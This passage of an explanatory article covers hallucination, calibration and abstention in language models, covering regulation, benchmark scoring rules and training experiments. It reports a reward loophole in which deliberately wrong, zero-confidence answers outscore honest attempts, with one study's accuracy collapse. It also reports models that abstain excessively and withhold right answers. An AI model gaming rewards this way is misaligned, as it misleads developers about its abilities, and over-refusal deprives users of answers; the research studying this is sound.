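NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) comes closer to covering what a model knows, because its provision MAP 2.2 recommends that organisations document a system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output. The framework also recommends reporting measures of uncertainty with test results, but these describe the evaluator's uncertainty about the score, such as a margin of error of 3 points, and not the model's confidence in each answer.

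The accompanying Generative AI Profile (2024) lists confabulation among 12 risks and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. A wrong answer that began "I'm not sure, but" would therefore fit this definition less well than the same answer without a warning.

The profile's suggested actions are more general than its definition. They include comparing a system's output with known correct answers, checking its sources and citations, and not drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. An organisation could do all of this and still report only accuracy. The profile doesn't prescribe ECE, the Brier score or an abstention rate, or set a threshold. Both NIST documents are voluntary.

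### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a model. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

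The law therefore binds developers but includes no measure of hallucination, calibration or uncertainty. Someone checking compliance would compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework. If the framework didn't mention calibration, releasing a badly calibrated model wouldn't breach it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also addresses severe harms from the most advanced models.

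| Rule | What it names | Measure or threshold | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy | Provider declares its own metrics, with no fixed threshold | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A tendency to "hallucinate" | None for hallucination | No, but the duties behind it do |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "Knowledge limits" | None | No |
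| NIST Generative AI Profile | Confabulation | None | No |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | None for factual reliability | Yes |

Britain relies on less formal guidance. Computer Weekly reported that Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, told the ODI's launch event that the government frames regulation around principles because it favours innovation. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for British public bodies, sets a baseline for testing and lists accuracy, fairness and transparency among the qualities to evaluate. Departments can adapt the framework to their own services.

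### Should a rule name the metric?

Leaving the choice of metric to evaluators lets them pick a test that suits how the system will be used. NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, recommends judging a system by its intended purpose and by what could happen if it fails. A hospital may need a model that refers doubtful cases to staff, while a novelist looking for ideas may not mind an invented fact. A law that named one measure could also become outdated, or developers could learn to satisfy it without improving their models.

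A fixed limit on wrong answers could exclude the better model. Suppose a regulator allowed wrong answers on at most 10% of questions. Model X gets 85 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 3. Model Y gets 20 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 72. Only Y passes, but if each right answer earns one point, X scores higher at any penalty up to about 16 points per wrong answer. Y is therefore better only for users who need to be at least 94% sure before they act.

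NPL also observes that organisations don't know how to choose the right metrics, which is a reason to prescribe one. If every developer chooses its own, buyers can't compare products, and each developer can pick the measure that makes its model look best. An open rule may also help small companies less than large ones, which can employ specialists to design their tests.

A regulator could prescribe the measurements and let users decide what results are acceptable. It might require developers to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a common test, and the accuracy at each level of stated confidence. A hospital and a novelist could then use the same figures but penalize errors and abstentions differently. New York City already does something similar for automated hiring tools. Auditors must compare the tool's selection rate for each demographic group with its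 rate for the group it selects most often, and employers must publish the results, but the rules set no passing score.

This would make products easier to compare without forcing every user to accept the same level of risk. The regulator would still have to choose the questions and keep them out of training data. Better calibration results would also help only the people who use them. The second International AI Safety Report, which Computer Weekly cites, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, partly because they overlook signs of error. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about asylum support would not see a buyer's table of calibration results, so the answer itself would still need to say that its figure might be out of date.

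## Would scoring benchmarks differently change what models do?

Evaluators could penalise confident errors without waiting for a regulator, because whoever runs a benchmark chooses its scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators also tell the model, next to each question, how errors and abstentions will be scored. They call this an open rubric.

### Telling the model how the marks work

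*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the instruction used. For a confidence threshold of 75%, the instruction begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. An equivalent version instead states the penalty of 3 points per error. When there is no penalty for errors, the instruction is to guess if unsure and never abstain.

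If a model isn't told the penalty for errors, it gives the same replies whether it loses nothing or 9 points for a wrong answer, so its score depends on whether its usual level of caution suits that penalty. If it is told, it can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high, as students do when they know how an exam penalises mistakes. This removes cautious models' disadvantage on accuracy. GPT-5-mini, for example, overtook o4-mini on SimpleQA when both were told to guess.

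### A consistency check on four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination:

1. The model answers the same question twice, independently.
2. The same model then sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the first answer stands. If not, the reply becomes "I don't know".

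They ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
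| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowers Grok 4's score from 0.49 to 0.36. Per 100 questions, Grok gave about 49 right answers and 47 wrong ones without the check, and 36 right and 15 wrong with it. The check removed 13 right answers and 32 wrong ones, but accuracy reflects only the lost right answers. If wrong answers are penalized, the check raises the score when the penalty for each is more than 13 ÷ 32, or about 0.4 points. A developer who left out the check to keep the higher accuracy would therefore give up a better score at a hidden penalty of 1.

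When the rule is stated, the check raises Grok's score from 0.49 to 0.51 without a penalty and from 0.22 to 0.26 with a penalty of 1. It helps all four models at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage a developer to adopt the check, while scoring by ordinary accuracy discourages it.

Part of this result comes from a change in the check, because a model told never to abstain can't reply "I don't know." In that condition, the model chose the better of its two answers instead. Grok's rise to 0.51 therefore shows that choosing between two attempts helps slightly, and it might have helped under ordinary accuracy too. The check also improves all four models' scores under a hidden penalty of 1, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it even if the model never saw the rule.

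Stating the rule also helps on its own, though. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check, about as much as the check did without the stated rule. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check helped more than stating the rule.

### Why never answering would have scored higher

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them. To score above zero, a model must get more than 75% of its attempts right at a penalty of 3, and more than 90% at a penalty of 9.

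Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, it scores 42 − 54 = −12, even though 70% of its answers are right. If it could identify and withhold 20 doubtful answers, half of them wrong, it would keep 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones and score 32 − 24 = 8.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. However, a model could also get a negative score if it estimated its chances fairly well but failed to compare the estimate with the threshold in the prompt.

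### Do models follow the stated threshold?

Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate these explanations. The main experiment tested 12 versions of four open models, taken from three stages of their training, on 1,000 short factual questions. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model complies with a threshold if it answers the questions where its own probability of being right is above the threshold and declines the rest. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but if it stays fixed, a compliant model can't answer more questions as the threshold rises, or decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%.

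For 500 of the questions, the prompt included the rule either alone or with the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a huge effect, even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. The threshold had almost none. Raising it from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points with the line and −5.5 points without it, when it should have made the models more cautious. Without the line, an average of 13.5% of questions received decisions that don't fit any fixed belief. The share reached 40% in one model. (The stated threshold might itself have changed what a model believed, which the experiment can't rule out.)

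The 91% abstention rate at a threshold of 75% does not by itself show that the models were obeying the rule. Other small changes in wording also had large effects. At the same threshold, a request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%. When the prompt had no threshold but permitted "I don't know", the models abstained 55% of the time.

Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

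Moon also ran a test in which models didn't have to estimate their chances of being right. On 50 questions, each model saw its own answer, a stated probability that the answer was right, and the scoring rule, then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to estimate their own chances, they hardly adjusted their abstentions.

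At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by never answering. This was partly because they knew too little, since they were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer everything. We can't tell from a negative score how much of the problem is ignorance and how much is bad decisions about when to answer.

These are small models, and frontier models may follow instructions better. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the four finished models didn't detectably abstain more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, while the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon cites another study in which large models responded to a stated threshold but didn't fully follow it. For example, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

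### Training a model on a threshold

If instructions aren't enough, a developer could train a model to follow them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this at ByteDance with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (They are not the group behind the Behavioral Alignment Score.) For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold at random, put it in the prompt and rewarded the model using the scoring rule for that threshold.

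This failed in preliminary tests. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold it was given. It also abstained too much at a threshold of zero, where wrong guesses are not penalized, and was often less accurate than a model trained the usual way.

Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, it correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt still made it answer 93% of questions at 75%. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At 75%, a threshold missing from its training, it scored higher than it would have by never answering.

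### Training a model to state its chances

Wu and colleagues had more success when they took the threshold out of the prompt. The model answers every problem and states its confidence p, and a separate program withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold. During training, the reward is an average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At each threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, which is the open-rubric rule stretched to run from −1 to 1. The answer stands at every threshold up to p and counts as an abstention above that, so the average is

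right answer: 2p − p²
wrong answer: −p²

This equals accuracy minus the Brier score, the reward that Damani and colleagues had reached by another route.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
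| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for accuracy minus Brier score | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Rewarding calibration didn't reduce the small model's accuracy, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did. The small model had an advantage in this comparison because it had just trained on mathematics problems with this kind of reward.

On SimpleQA, which has no mathematics, the improvement was smaller. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but higher than Grok 4's 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. The small model had become better at ranking its answers, but it was still overconfident. It answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means that its average confidence was probably still about 50%.

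The exact reward matters because of the loophole mentioned earlier, which makes giving up attractive if the Brier score counts for more than accuracy. If it counts double, an honest model with a chance p of being right expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

An honest attempt has a negative average score whenever p is below 50%. At 30%, for instance, it averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

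Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model that had to answer questions from supplied texts, some of which they had removed. On the hardest questions, the model was right 21.0% of the time after training on accuracy alone, 20.3% with the ordinary Brier weight, and 9.6% with the doubled weight. On the easiest questions, accuracy fell less, from 62.7% after training on accuracy alone to 53.0% with the doubled weight. Doubling the weight made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

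A developer can avoid the loophole by building the reward from error penalties. Tan and colleagues prove that if the reward averages the open-rubric penalties over thresholds, a deliberately wrong answer is never the better choice, whatever weight each threshold gets.

### Changing only the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention without training. They prompted models to give a confidence figure, told them the payoffs and gave them five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the model's confidence that its answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which means when p is above 70%.

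After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway, to see whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one. Their score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than abstaining at random. Averaged over three models, their prompt scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions.

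GPT-5 mini was an exception. The table shows its results on PopQA. The last column is calculated from the others, using the payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4 for every method.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Errors withheld | Right answers withheld | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% | 0.45 |
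| Least confident answers removed afterwards | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% | 0.34 |

I-CALM does far better than the ordinary prompt, but always abstaining would earn 0.4 points per question. GPT-5 mini was right on only about 64% of the questions it answered, below the 70% needed for answering to earn more than abstaining. The instruction to say "I don't know" earned more under these payoffs, although it made the model withhold over half of the answers it could have gotten right. With that instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions.

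Zong and colleagues found that the score for abstaining had the largest effect of any part of their prompt. Moon interprets their results as showing that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns, which would fit the finding that small models did not respond to the size of the threshold.

An advantage of removing the least confident answers afterwards, as in the table's third row, is that the threshold always has an effect. Moon tested a version that first corrects the model's confidence using questions with known answers. With this version, the model answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when the correction was learned on one set of questions and applied to harder ones, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on every question, so anyone using it needs labelled questions similar to those the model will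 face.

### Do benchmarks cause models to guess?

Models produce falsehoods before anyone scores them, so benchmark scores can't be the original cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove this for models that have only learned to predict the next word, even from text without errors. Such a model assigns a probability to every statement, so one could sort true statements from false ones by counting those above a certain probability as true. They show that a well-calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting. A model can't reliably sort birthdays that weren't in its training text, so it must get some wrong. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

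Their claim about benchmarks is meant to explain why later training hasn't removed these errors. It starts with the proof that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading. The proof shows what a model or developer would gain by guessing, but not that anyone acts on that incentive.

Experiments support the idea that changing the reward changes the model. Tan and colleagues found that models rewarded only for correctness were more overconfident than models also rewarded for calibration. The *Nature* experiment shows that frontier models also adjust to stated stakes without retraining, though too little. Moon's results are a reason for caution here, since a model may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the penalty for an error.

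The last step in the argument is that leaderboards lead developers to reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues assert this on the grounds that developers use scores to make decisions. The claim is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They compared scores with and without a check they had added, and no developer in the study had to make a decision.

Some evidence points to causes other than benchmarks. Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points during preference training, while accuracy hardly changed. In preference training, a model learns to produce the kind of reply that a judge preferred out of two. Judges who like confident replies could cause this overconfidence without any benchmark, although a developer might also choose the preference data based on how it affects benchmark scores.

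OpenAI's own models are a partial counterexample too. GPT-5-mini's abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, at a time when most prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Developers evidently respond to other pressures as well, such as customer complaints. A stronger test would compare abstention rates in models released before and after a major leaderboard changed its scoring rule, ideally on questions outside the leaderboard.

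### Objections to open rubrics

Users rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be, so a model could do well with an open rubric and still guess in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rule are more realistic. They suggest that such questions could also test whether a model can judge the seriousness of an error for itself, if evaluators can agree on the harm. In the meantime, a company that deploys a model can set the threshold itself. A hospital, for example, could include a 90% confidence threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions. This would help only if the threshold still worked alongside other instructions, and in OLMo 3 a request for brevity cancelled its effect. An evaluator would therefore need to test the same questions with and without the rule, and with unrelated instructions added.

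Another objection is that no single threshold suits everyone. Open rubrics allow for this because evaluators can repeat the test at several penalties. This needn't be expensive, since the whole *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56. Choosing a headline score is harder because the ranking can change with the penalty. With the rule stated and no check, GPT-5 scores 0.50 to Grok 4's 0.49 when errors carry no penalty, but 0.18 to Grok 4's 0.22 when each error loses 1 point. A leaderboard could average scores across penalties, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

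The most practical worry is that models will learn to abstain too much. The ByteDance model did so even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and Moon cites work in which training with an option to abstain led models to decline everything. A leaderboard that used only a penalty of 9 would make this worse, because a model that never answered would have ranked above all four frontier models. Including a test with no penalty counters this, because a model that always abstains scores zero there and any right answer beats that. Evaluators can also check how many right answers a model withholds by requiring a guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. By this measure, GPT-5 mini withheld 19% of its right answers with the I-CALM prompt and 53% with the simple instruction to say "I don't know".
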